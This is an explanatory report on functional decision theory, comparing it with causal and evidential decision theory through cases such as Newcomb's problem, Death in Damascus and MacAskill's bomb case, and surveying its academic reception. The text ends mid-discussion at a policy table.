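# How academic philosophers have received and criticised functional decision theory

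## What does functional decision theory say, and how does it differ from the standard theories?

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice. According to FDT, an agent should choose as if she were determining the output of her decision function everywhere that function runs. A decision function is a fixed set of rules that takes in what an agent believes, wants and has observed, and returns an act. The same function can run in more than one place, such as in a twin who reasons exactly as she does or in the mind of someone who has built an accurate model of her.

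Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2017) give the fullest statement of functional decision theory (FDT) in *Functional Decision Theory*. Decision theory studies what a person ought to do given what she believes and wants. Since the late 1970s, philosophers in the field have split mainly between causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), and Yudkowsky and Soares proposed FDT as a better alternative to both. Few academics have agreed. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the moral philosopher William MacAskill (2019) remarked that many people in the "rationality community", the online circle that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, took the theory very seriously while academic decision theorists did not.

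Yudkowsky and Soares worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tries to prevent human extinction from artificial superintelligence. MIRI's researchers wanted a decision theory for artificial agents because such agents will often deal with copies of themselves and with people who have already predicted their actions. A computer program is easier to copy than a human brain, and often easier to predict.

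### Three readings of "if"

On all three theories, an agent should do the act with the highest expected utility. To calculate an act's expected utility, she lists its possible outcomes, multiplies the value of each by its probability if she does the act, and adds up the results. (Yudkowsky and Soares use dollars to stand for value, and this report does the same.) The theories differ in how they define an outcome's probability if she does the act.

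Suppose an agent can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If we learn that she took the $1, that is evidence that she had a reason to, perhaps because a stranger nearby was buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she actually took the $100, taking the $1 instead would have left her $99 poorer, because her choice would not have caused such a stranger to be there.

An evidential decision theorist relies on the first kind of thought. The agent should choose the act that would be the best news, and ordinary conditional probability measures how good the news is:

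EDT(P, x) = argmaxₐ E[ V | Obs = x, Act = a ]

Here P stands for the agent's probabilities, x for what she has observed, V for the value of the outcome, and E for the expectation, or probability-weighted average, of that value. The bar means "given that", and argmaxₐ means the act a that makes the quantity after it largest.

A causal decision theorist relies on the second kind. The agent should choose the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility:

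CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E[ V | do(Act = a), Obs = x ]

G is a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects. The operator "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To apply it, the agent sets her act to a in the diagram, updates the effects downstream of it, and leaves the rest as it was. Correlations between her act and things it does not cause then have no effect on the sum.

A functional decision theorist proceeds almost exactly like the causal one, but makes the change at a different point in the diagram. The agent should choose the output that would be best for her decision function to give, wherever that function runs. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula:

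FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E[ V | do( FDT(P, G, x) = a ) ]

She now sets the output of her function on the input (P, G, x) to a. Her physical act depends on that output, and other things may too, so the diagram G needs arrows from the output to them as well. In the first two formulas, the observation x appears after the bar as a known fact, but in the third it is only part of the function's input. This change has large consequences once an agent has seen something relevant.

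FDT appears on both sides of the formula, which looks circular. On the left, it is the act that the calculation returns. On the right, it is a label in the agent's model for a quantity, and she can use this label before she works out the value. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, which shows how a program can contain an accurate description of itself.

In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein and Soares summarise the theory in a slogan: intervene on your algorithm, not on your action. Alexander Kocurek, a philosopher who favours CDT, offers another in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*: "be the kind of agent it would be best to be".

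The three formulas give the same answer when an agent's act correlates only with things it causes, as in most of ordinary life. They can give different answers when someone has predicted the agent's act, or when the agent and something else in the world share a common source.

### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the standard example in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, while box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes (two-boxing) or only box B (one-boxing). Before the agent chooses, a predictor who gets such choices right 99% of the time puts $1,000,000 in box B if she forecasts one-boxing, or nothing if she forecasts two-boxing, and then leaves.

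An EDT agent treats each act as a clue to the prediction. Given that she one-boxes, box B is 99% likely to be full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that she two-boxes, it is only 1% likely to be full, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first figure at one point, which is a slip.)

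A CDT agent reasons that she can no longer change what is in box B. If p is the probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so she takes both boxes. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so she usually finds box B empty. Defenders of CDT reply that the game rewards people for being irrational, and it is also disputed whether FDT agents really do better.

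An FDT agent draws a diagram with arrows from the output of her decision function to both her act and the predictor's forecast. When she sets the output to "one box", the probability that box B is full becomes 0.99, and when she sets it to "both", it becomes 0.01. She therefore calculates the same expected payoffs as the EDT agent, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, and she one-boxes.

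Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a convinced one-boxer cannot gain an extra $1,000 by taking both boxes, even if she is nearly certain that box B is full. They say she cannot hold the full box fixed while she imagines taking both, because her decision function would have to return "both", and the predictor's model of her would then have returned it too. This does not require any signal to travel backwards in time. An FDT agent can hold ordinary beliefs about physics; she only thinks it a mistake to imagine her choice changing while an accurate model of that choice stays the same.

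All this assumes that the forecast depends on the agent's function. Levinstein and Soares describe a case in which it does not. Suppose 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, the agent has blue eyes, and she knows that the predictor considered only eye colour. Reasoning differently would not have changed the forecast, so under FDT she should take both boxes.

### Calculators in different cities

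Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation behind the extra arrows subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each depends subjunctively on that function, and both would behave differently if its output were different. Their example is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If someone enters 6288 + 1048 into both and one shows 7336, the other will too, barring a fault, even though neither sends the other a signal and their designs may be quite different.

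Two calculators can agree without a causal link between them. Any two calculators on Earth share much of their history, which could be a common cause of the agreement, so Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one of them on the far side of the universe, where aliens have worked out arithmetic for themselves. The displays still agree. The link might be described in terms of mathematical structure or universals.

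Functional decision theory treats causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe writes down what a calculator in Paris displays, her note depends on the display both causally and subjunctively, because she would have written something different had the display been different. Correlation alone is not enough for subjunctive dependence. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, someone who knew that they matched could infer the colour of one from the colour of the other, but replacing the Paris calculator with a green one would not change the colour of the one in Tokyo.

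The predictor in Newcomb's problem is meant to resemble the second calculator. She does not need to run the agent's function, only to have an accurate representation of it, such as a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. If the representation is flawed, the dependence is weaker but does not disappear, as with two calculators that sometimes make errors.

Yudkowsky and Soares define FDT by analogy with CDT, replacing causal dependence with subjunctive dependence. A CDT agent lets everything causally downstream of her act vary and holds the rest fixed, while an FDT agent does the same with everything that depends subjunctively on her decision function's output. The definition relies on a clear notion of subjunctive dependence, but critics such as MacAskill and the decision theorist Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, find the notion unclear. Yudkowsky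 and Soares also concede that they have no general method for discovering what subjunctively depends on what.

### Four more problems

In the **twin dilemma**, a version of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that this is a version of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in the role of box B. A CDT agent defects because defecting gets her $1,000 more whatever the twin does. An EDT agent cooperates because her cooperation would be evidence that the twin cooperates too. An FDT agent also cooperates, reasoning that the same function produces both choices.

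In the **smoking lesion** problem, FDT agrees with CDT rather than EDT. Smoking does not cause cancer in this scenario. A lesion causes people to love smoking and also, 99% of the time, to develop fatal lung cancer; people without the lesion develop it 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. An EDT agent refrains, because smoking would be strong evidence that she will get cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares show that her calculation is the same as in Newcomb's problem, with refraining in place of one-boxing and survival in place of the full box. A CDT agent's calculation carries over in the same way, so she smokes. The FDT agent needs a new diagram, because the cancer does not model her decision and so no arrow runs to it from her decision function. She smokes, although she one-boxes in Newcomb's problem. Allan Gibbard and William Harper,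 who helped to found CDT, argued in 1978 that a rational agent could not consistently do both.

Yudkowsky offered a test of whether the difference between a predictor and a lesion is real or only suits the theory. In it, a CDT agent is offered two binding commitments well in advance, one to take a single box and one not to smoke. She will gladly accept the first, because it takes effect before the prediction and so causes box B to be full. She will turn down the second, because it does nothing for her health. By CDT's own standards, then, the two problems differ in some way that matters to a decision, although this does not show that she should one-box when she has made no commitment.

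The smoking lesion is, however, a weak counterexample to EDT. Ellery Eells's "tickle defence" holds, roughly, that an agent who notices her own craving already has evidence that she has the lesion. Smoking gives her no further evidence, so EDT can recommend it, as the other theories do. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and call the problem badly confused, because if everyone in the population followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and the correlation that is supposed to deter the EDT agent would not exist.

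They prefer a case about blackmail. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether an agent's house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. It sends her a letter if exactly one of two things is true: the house is clean and she will pay $1,000 on reading the letter, or the house has termites and she will not pay. If she gets the letter and pays, the house must be clean, and if she refuses, it must have termites. An EDT agent therefore pays, even if she knows her own mind perfectly. CDT and FDT agents refuse, since paying has no effect on whether the house has termites.

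**Parfit's hitchhiker**, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is the first case in which FDT differs from both CDT and EDT. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she pays $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. For the agent, dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Once safe in the city, an FDT agent pays, but a CDT agent sees nothing to gain by paying, and an EDT agent sees no good news in it. Neither of the latter two can honestly promise to pay, so the driver probably leaves them in the desert.

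In **transparent Newcomb**, from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006), the agent can see inside both boxes. One box holds $1,000, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the other, box B, if she predicts that the agent would take only box B on seeing both boxes full. If the agent does see both boxes full, a CDT or EDT agent takes both and gets $1,001,000, while an FDT agent takes only box B and gets $1,000,000.

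| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | both boxes | one box | one box |
| Twin dilemma | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Smoking lesion | smoke | refrain (without the tickle defence) | smoke |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, once in the city | refuse to pay | refuse to pay | pay |
| Transparent Newcomb, both boxes full | both boxes | both boxes | one box |

Many people would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is inconsistent because the two problems have the same structure. In each, someone gives the agent a benefit worth $1,000,000 if she predicts that the agent will afterwards give up $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that seeing the money in the box inclines people to take it, while a sense of moral obligation to the driver who saved their life inclines them to pay.

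### Judging a policy before the facts are in

The last two rows of the table require a different measure, the prior expected utility of a policy. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to each observation the agent might make. Its prior expected utility is its expected utility calculated with the probabilities she held before making any observation in the problem. In transparent Newcomb, she might see box B full or empty, and in each case she can take one box or both, so there are four policies.

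The policy "one box if B is full, both if it is empty" has a prior expected utility of $990,010. With probability 0.99 the predictor is right and fills box B, and the agent collects $1,000,000. With probability 0.01 the predictor is wrong and leaves box B empty, and the agent collects the $1,000 in box A. One-boxing whatever she sees is worth $990,000. Two-boxing whatever she sees is worth only $11,000, because the predictor will nearly always have left box B empty. The remaining policy, taking both boxes if B is full and only B if it is empty, is worth $10,010.

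The calculation for the hitchhiker is similar. If her policy is to pay, she has a 99% chance of losing $1,000 and a 1% chance that the driver wrongly doubts her, for an expected loss of $10,990. If her policy is to refuse, the expected loss is $990,000. CDT and EDT agents instead make their comparison after reaching the city, when the choice is between losing $1,000 and losing nothing.

FDT treats an observation as an input to the agent's decision function. An agent who sees that box B is full does not take this as a fixed fact. She asks what would follow if her function, given the sight of a full box, returned one act or the other. If it returned "both", the predictor would probably have foreseen this, and she would probably be looking at an empty box. Her calculation therefore has to include situations she can see she is not in, weighted by the probabilities they had before she looked.

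Strictly, the formula ranks acts one input at a time. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they would rather rank whole policies, but kept to acts for simplicity because, as far as they can tell, the difference matters only when several agents are involved. The reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, gives an example where it can matter. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to an agent and offers her $10 or $20. A simulation determines what she would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and she gets nothing if the two choices differ. An agent who picks each act separately may settle for $10, because she expects her counterpart to take $10. An agent who picks a policy takes $20 whichever way the coin lands. The page describes a related theory, proposed by the programmer Wei Dai in 2009, which ranks policies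 by prior expected utility from the start, and commentators usually interpret FDT similarly. The forum post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes the idea more simply as acting the way it would have been good to have committed yourself to act.

Such an agent will sometimes pass up money it could take. *Coherent Care*, an essay by a defender of Dai's theory, uses a variant of transparent Newcomb in which the predictor fills box B for agents who would leave box A alone even if they saw that box B was empty. If this predictor is also right 99% of the time, the best policy is to leave box A when B is empty and take both boxes when B is full, which has a prior expected utility of $990,990. Taking both boxes regardless is worth $11,000. But in the 1% of cases where the predictor is wrong, the agent with the better policy finds box B empty, leaves the $1,000 in box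 A, and gets nothing.

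## How did the theory reach philosophy journals, and what happened to it there?

FDT took shape over about ten years, mostly in documents that MIRI published itself. Yudkowsky's 2010 report on his timeless decision theory already contained the test with the two binding commitments. In 2015 Soares and Benja Fallenstein, another MIRI researcher, wrote about how an artificial agent that can read its own source code should choose, and devised the blackmail case with the termites. Neither work appeared in a philosophy journal.

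Soares then wrote "Cheating Death in Damascus" with Levinstein, a decision theorist at Rutgers University and the University of Illinois. MIRI announced the paper in March 2017, in *New paper* (2017), and the two presented it that May at the Formal Epistemology Workshop in Seattle. The workshop version of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which has Soares as first author, describes FDT as a generalisation of Dai's updateless decision theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory.

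Yudkowsky and Soares posted their longer, more ambitious paper on a preprint server in October 2017 and revised it in May 2018. They claim that by following a single rule, FDT agents resist extortion, form successful voting coalitions and never need to bind themselves in advance. A philosophy journal rejected the paper. *The Journal of Philosophy*, one of the leading journals in the discipline, published their paper with Levinstein, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, in May 2020 (volume 117, pages 237-266), now with Levinstein as first author. Its abstract was slightly milder than the workshop version's, saying that CDT and EDT faced "counterexamples" rather than "fatal counterexamples".

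### What the referee objected to

The rejection is publicly known because one of the referees, Schwarz, wrote about it on his blog in 2018, without naming the journal. He does not normally publish his reports, but he made an exception partly because Yudkowsky and Soares were well known outside academia and partly to explain why their theory was having a hard time within it. He had recommended that the editors allow a resubmission with major revisions, but they rejected the paper because it still had serious problems after one round of revision. Schwarz found this understandable, since highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions, though he thought the paper "could probably have been published after a few rounds of major revisions".

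Schwarz defends CDT and thinks FDT gives insane advice, but he kept that disagreement separate from his verdict on the paper, remarking that he is rarely convinced by the arguments in papers that journals do publish. His four standards were that a paper should make a significant point, make it clearly, place itself correctly in the existing literature, and support its main claims with coherent arguments. He thought the paper met only the first.

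Schwarz also found it unclear which question an FDT agent asks herself. In some passages Yudkowsky and Soares have her ask what would happen if FDT recommended taking one box. In others they seem to have her ask what would happen if she took one box, and they treat the two questions as the same. Schwarz thought this was a serious problem because causal decision theorists ask the second question. Since the 1970s Gibbard, Harper and others have defined the value of an act by what would be the case if the agent did it. If Yudkowsky and Soares agree, then FDT is a special case of CDT that relies on unusual claims about what would happen, and they need to argue for those claims. Suppose the agent in transparent Newcomb can see that box B is empty. By the normal rules of English, if she took only that box she would get nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares seemed to be saying that she would get a million.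 Schwarz advised them to drop all such claims and state the theory using only the first question.

Schwarz similarly complained that the paper neglected the literature on CDT. Philosophers have worked out many detailed versions of the theory, but Yudkowsky and Soares passed over nearly all of them in favour of one they drew from Pearl, which Schwarz called comparatively sketchy. This affected one of their main criticisms, that a CDT agent has to imagine an impossible situation in which her body takes one box while her decision function still returns "both". Schwarz asked who had ever said so, and replied that when a causal decision theorist imagines taking one box, she imagines her decision function returning "one box". He also named two earlier theories close to FDT that the paper did not mention.

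Yudkowsky and Soares also treat their counterexamples to CDT and EDT as uncontroversial. Against EDT they use medical cases like the smoking lesion, although Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, who defend EDT, have argued that an EDT agent would go wrong in such cases only if they were highly unusual. Against CDT they use a case of Ahmed's in which Death predicts where a person will be, but Schwarz reported that most causal decision theorists do not think CDT fails there. He knew of no case in which a properly stated CDT gave a problematic verdict, and he suspected that Ahmed would say the same of EDT. Showing that both theories fail therefore takes more than repeating familiar cases and asserting that the theories get them wrong.

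Schwarz also thought that some of the arguments contained plain mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an EDT agent who is certain she will do some act must do it. He guessed they were reasoning that if the alternative has probability zero, its expected utility given that she does it is undefined, and that any defined utility is better than an undefined one. Many philosophers reject the first step, and he could not see why anyone would accept the second. Yudkowsky and Soares also say they can use a theorem by James Joyce, which derives a version of CDT from more basic rules about rational preference. Joyce's theorem assumes that when an agent supposes she does an act, the act is certain under that supposition. This assumption can fail for an FDT agent. If she supposes that her function refuses to pay blackmailers, she may conclude that nobody would blackmail her, in which case she never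 gets to refuse.

All of this comes from one referee, a committed opponent of the theory, but it is specific enough that readers can check most of it against the preprint. Most of the faults he lists could be repaired without giving up FDT. In October 2022, replying to a reader who wrote that FDT passes every test and other theories do not, Schwarz gave two more reasons for its lack of success among philosophers. He said that FDT was still only a sketch, whereas CDT and EDT had precise formulations, and that its supporters usually defended it with "hubris".

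### Death in Damascus

The paper with Levinstein takes a narrower approach. Philosophers are split over Newcomb's problem, so Levinstein and Soares instead rest their case on variants of Death in Damascus where they expect nearly everyone to agree about the right act. Gibbard and Harper introduced the original story in 1978.

In their variant, Death knocks on an agent's door in Damascus and tells her that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay where she is, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. She values her life at $1,000. Death predicted yesterday which city she would be in, he must go to that city whatever she does now, and he predicts perfectly. (Levinstein and Soares say that a nearly perfect predictor would do as well.)

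A CDT agent has trouble making up her mind. Suppose she is 90% sure that she will stay, and so 90% sure that Death will be in Damascus. Staying is worth 0.1 × $1,000 = $100, while fleeing is worth 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899, so she leans towards fleeing. But as she does, she becomes more confident that Death will be in Aleppo, and staying starts to look better.

Joyce, who defends CDT, responds that the agent should treat each calculation as new evidence about what she will do, adjust her confidence, and recalculate until her confidence stops changing. That happens when she is 50.05% confident that she will stay, at which point she expects each act to be worth $499.50. She may then do either. Frank Arntzenius, who has a similar account, thinks CDT determines only what she should believe at this stage, not what she should do. On either account, she will sometimes pay a dollar to travel to Aleppo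 and die there.

An FDT agent avoids this expense by staying. If her decision function returned "flee", Death would be waiting in Aleppo, and she would die a dollar poorer. If it returned "stay", she would still die but would keep the dollar.

Losing a dollar is a weak counterexample, so Levinstein and Soares turn to Ahmed's version, which Schwarz had called contested. Travel to Aleppo is now free, and a man offers to sell the agent a truly random coin for $1. Death can foresee whether she buys the coin, but not how it lands. If she buys it and lets it choose her city, she has an even chance of surviving. If she does not, Death finds her. A CDT agent still doesn't buy the coin. She regards Death's location as already settled, so at least one of the two cities must be worth $500 or more to her, while letting the coin choose is worth only $499 after its price. Schwarz explains the reasoning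 in *Dicing with death* with someone who is completely undecided. She is already 50% confident that she would survive if she stayed, and 50% confident that she would survive if she left, so the coin appears to add nothing.

Levinstein and Soares write that they find it hard to believe that even a firm defender of CDT would refuse the coin. They concede in a footnote that some version of CDT other than Joyce's or Arntzenius's might recommend buying it, so they built a further case meant to work against every standard version.

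### Death on Olympus

This time the agent can stay in Damascus, travel to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Escaping Death now means living forever, which she values at $1,000. If she dies on Olympus, she gets to talk with the gods afterwards, and the conversation is worth $1,501 to her. Dying there is therefore worth $1,501 − $1,001 = $500 on balance, and surviving there is worth $1,000 − $1,001 = −$1. The payoffs in *Cheating Death in Damascus* are these, in dollars:

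| The agent goes to | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Levinstein and Soares give the problem to Carl, who follows CDT, and Fiona, who follows FDT. Wherever Death is, Carl would do better in either Aleppo or Damascus than on Olympus. Olympus is therefore causally dominated, meaning that another act does better in every state of the world that the agent cannot affect. Carl rules it out and goes to one of the two cities. Whichever he picks, Death meets him there and he gets nothing.

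Fiona considers only the diagonal from the top left of the table to the bottom right, because if her decision function returned "Aleppo", Death would have predicted Aleppo, and the same goes for the other two places. Her options are worth 0, 0 and 500, so she chooses the mountain.

The case works against every version of CDT that forbids dominated acts. The only exception Levinstein and Soares know of is a theory that Wolfgang Spohn presents as a form of CDT, which also recommends one-boxing. But an EDT agent climbs Olympus too, because climbing is excellent evidence that Death will be there and she will get her $500. MIRI's announcement that FDT beats all earlier theories "in every case" was therefore too strong. Levinstein and Soares use a separate case against EDT, the termite blackmail, in which an EDT agent pays and an FDT agent refuses.

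The overall argument is that each older theory makes one mistake about correlations. An EDT agent acts on some that she should ignore, such as the one between paying up and having a sound house, while a CDT agent fails to act on some that matter, such as the one between her journey and Death's. An FDT agent acts only on those that would survive a change in her function's output. No single case in the paper is a problem for both rivals, but only the FDT agent does well in both of these.

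How much the Olympus case proves depends on whether it is really less controversial than Newcomb's problem. In both, a predictor has already fixed the state of the world, and people who choose a dominated act end up richer. If Carl goes to Aleppo and finds Death there, he can truthfully say that climbing would have left him a dollar worse off, and a philosopher who accepts this sort of defence of two-boxing can accept it here too. One difference favours Levinstein and Soares. A two-boxer doesn't regret her choice once she has made it, whereas Carl's theory leaves him wishing he had chosen the other city, whichever one he picks. But he never wishes he had climbed the mountain, so his regret is no argument for climbing.

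### What the published paper leaves open

Levinstein and Soares admit that their theory is incomplete. An agent following FDT has to work out what would happen if her function returned a different output. Because the function's actual output is a mathematical fact, she has to reason about counterlogicals, which are conditionals whose "if" part is logically impossible. She also needs a way to tell when a predictor's rough model of her is similar enough to her own algorithm to count. In *Cheating Death in Damascus* they write that "there is as yet no full theory of counterlogicals or functional similarity", and that FDT needs one to succeed unless someone finds another way to formulate it. They call their account a sketch, to be developed over a series of papers, and argue that in the cases they discuss it is clear enough what depends on what.

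That is less clear in the last two cases. In Andy Egan's Psychopath Button, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths, but she is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press it. Levinstein and Soares say a functional decision theorist could model this in several ways, and they choose to treat being a psychopath as a matter of how one would act in various circumstances. Since the agent's algorithm determines how she would act, it also determines whether she is a psychopath, so she does not press the button. In a footnote they mention another model, in which psychopathy bypasses her reasoning and partly controls her behaviour directly.

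Joyce's Murder Lesion problem needs even more interpretation. An agent can shoot at a tyrant. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing −30, and not shooting 0. A fifth of people have a brain lesion that steadies their nerve but makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot and all of them miss. Of those without it, 10% shoot and all of them hit. The lesion is supposed to influence people's choices, but FDT is a fixed function that always returns the same output for the same input, so a lesion can't change its answer. Levinstein and Soares conclude that the lesion must sometimes bypass FDT.

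They suggest one way this could happen. With probability y, a built-in program makes the agent shoot or hold back regardless of what FDT recommends. With probability 1 − y, the agent does what FDT recommends, and in those cases she has the ordinary 20% chance of having the lesion. Shooting is then worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so the option adds 2 − 2y overall, and FDT recommends shooting. They warn that filling in the story differently would create different problems with different answers.

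They also grant that people who shoot may do worse on average than people who do not, and attribute this to factors outside FDT's control. Yet a page or two earlier they say it seems irrational for CDT agents, who sometimes shoot in this case, to do predictably worse than people who never shoot. If the excuse is good, causal decision theorists can use it too, as they have for decades with Newcomb's problem.

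The published paper also leaves out the theory's most disputed advice. It contains neither transparent Newcomb nor Parfit's hitchhiker, and a footnote mentions only that the version of FDT the two authors favour differs from CDT in a few further ways. Readers of *The Journal of Philosophy* therefore saw FDT's advice to climb Olympus but not its advice, in transparent Newcomb, to leave behind money they can see.

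### Later academic discussion

The two fullest criticisms by professional philosophers, Schwarz's and MacAskill's, both appeared as posts on websites. Journals and conference proceedings have discussed the theory less fully. Five later papers, a sample of those published as of December 2026, give an idea of the range. One defends FDT on a single point, two use it (one while criticising it), and two mention it in passing.

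In the proceedings of the 24th Amsterdam Colloquium, published in December 2024, Kocurek defends FDT without accepting it. He describes himself as a causal decision theorist and disagrees with the verdicts that Levinstein and Soares find intuitive, but he sets these disagreements aside to take up some of the work they had left for later. Supporters and critics alike regard the theory's reliance on counterpossibles as its main gap. Kocurek argues that the problem arises only for some agents and is solvable even for them.

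*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) appeared as a preprint in the same month as the journal paper. It takes the theory as given and applies it, following the procedure Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) borrows from Levinstein and Soares but also criticises them. Sjölander, a statistician at the Karolinska Institutet in Stockholm, complains that decision theorists declare one theory better than another without defining "better". One of his examples is Joyce's remark that he is convinced that CDT is right about Newcomb's problem. The other is a sentence in which Levinstein and Soares say that EDT gets certain cases right and CDT gets them wrong, which Sjölander says they give "no formal motivation" for. This is a little unfair to them. He takes the sentence to cover Newcomb's problem, but they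 wrote it about cases like Death in Damascus and go on to support it with payoffs. Unlike him, though, they do not define a general measure of performance.

His measure is the average payoff that would result if a policymaker could make a whole population follow a given theory. To calculate it, he adds a variable to the causal diagram for the theory that each agent follows, which he compares to the variable that Levinstein and Soares use for the agent's algorithm. He finds that in Newcomb's problem, CDT does better than EDT only if having everyone follow CDT instead of EDT raises the chance of a two-boxing prediction by less than the small prize divided by the large one. With the usual prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, that is one in a thousand, so EDT does better unless the predictor hardly responds to people's decision theories.

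Sjölander's proof implies that FDT earns as much as EDT, though he does not work out this result himself. He assumes that the predictor treats two theories alike if they lead everyone to the same act, so any theory that makes everyone one-box, as FDT does, earns as much as EDT. In his model, the agent's theory influences the prediction by ordinary causation, for instance through her eye movements or body language. Yudkowsky and Soares's explanation instead requires supposing that a mathematical function has a different output.

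Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, mentions Yudkowsky and Soares only in a footnote, as an example of people who accept neither EDT nor CDT and would take one box even when both are transparent. Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, defends CDT, but his argument also bears on FDT. He distinguishes two ways a predictor could work. One is to sort people into categories, such as by height, birthplace and whether they have taken a philosophy course, and use the record of how people in each category have chosen. A predictor could do this with present-day methods, and an accuracy above 50.05% is enough for EDT and CDT to recommend different choices. Neal argues that people facing such a predictor should take both boxes.

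A nearly perfect predictor, by contrast, would have to simulate each person's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, a person deciding cannot tell whether she is the real participant or the simulated one. Since the simulated participant's choice does cause the box to be filled, Neal concludes that even a CDT agent should take one box. An FDT agent would presumably take both boxes against a predictor who relies on categories, as Levinstein and Soares recommend against one who looks only at eye colour, and one box against a predictor who uses a simulation, since the simulation runs the agent's own function. Neal thus seems to reach FDT's answers to both versions of the opaque-box problem using only CDT and uncertainty about who one is.

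The other passing mention is in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024), by Isaacs and Levinstein, one of whom is also an expositor of FDT. They set out to explain what is wrong with EDT, and observe that Newcomb's problem cannot show it because other theories, including FDT, agree with EDT about that case.

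## Does the bomb case show that the theory gives absurd advice?

MacAskill's post *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* centres on a case in which following the theory leads to a painful death. The journal paper leaves out cases of this kind. MacAskill says he is not much of a decision theorist, and he warned that the post was sloppier than a philosophy paper should be. People were still arguing about his example in the summer of 2026.

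An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of her to predict her choice, and put a bomb in Left if the simulation took Right and nothing there if it took Left. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion predictions, and left a note saying that the simulation took Right, so the bomb is in Left.

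The agent is also the last person in the universe. She has a happy life, and she knows that she will never meet another agent or face another predicted choice. This removes the usual reasons for sticking to a rule that harms her, since nobody will hear how she chose and no later predictor will treat her differently because of it. Money is useless to her too, so the $100 has to stand for some small loss. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* uses the effort of cleaning instead.

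MacAskill thinks she should obviously take Right, and he defends this with a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who knows for certain which state the world is in and what each act will bring her should take the act that brings the most. Such an agent doesn't need expected utility, because she has no probabilities to weigh. MacAskill holds that any plausible decision theory must respect this principle, and FDT does not.

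An agent may never be completely certain of anything, even that there is a bomb in front of her. MacAskill answers that whatever counts as her evidence has probability 1 for her, and that a very similar principle could cover near-certainty. A simple calculation supports extending it this way. If she values her life at $10 million, paying $100 to avoid Left is worthwhile as long as she thinks the chance of a live bomb is above 1 in 100,000. An agent who is looking at the bomb will think the chance is far higher.

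### How each theory reaches its answer

A CDT agent takes Right. The predictor acted long ago, so her choice cannot affect whether the bomb is in Left, and she would rather lose $100 than die.

An EDT agent also takes Right. She has already seen inside both boxes, so her choice gives her no further evidence about their contents, whereas in Newcomb's problem it is evidence about what the opaque box contains. Given the bomb, she expects to burn if she takes Left and to lose $100 if she takes Right.

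An FDT agent treats the sight of the bomb and the note as an input to her decision function. If the function returned "Left" on that input, the predictor's simulation would have returned "Left" too, because it ran the same function. The predictor would then almost certainly have put no bomb in Left, and she would pay nothing. If the function returned "Right", the simulation would have too, the bomb would be in Left, and she would pay $100. Paying nothing is better, so she takes Left, where the bomb is, and burns to death.

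MacAskill finds this much more implausible than the worst advice that CDT or EDT gives. Schwarz made a similar complaint in 2018, using one case about blackmail and another about whether to have a child.

### The odds before the prediction

FDT's defenders start from what the agent could have expected before the predictor made its prediction, when she could compare a policy of taking Right with one of taking Left.

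| Policy | Predictor right (all but 1 in 10²⁴) | Predictor wrong (1 in 10²⁴) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Right | pays $100 | pays $100 | $100 |
| Take Left | pays nothing | burns to death | cost of death ÷ 10²⁴ |

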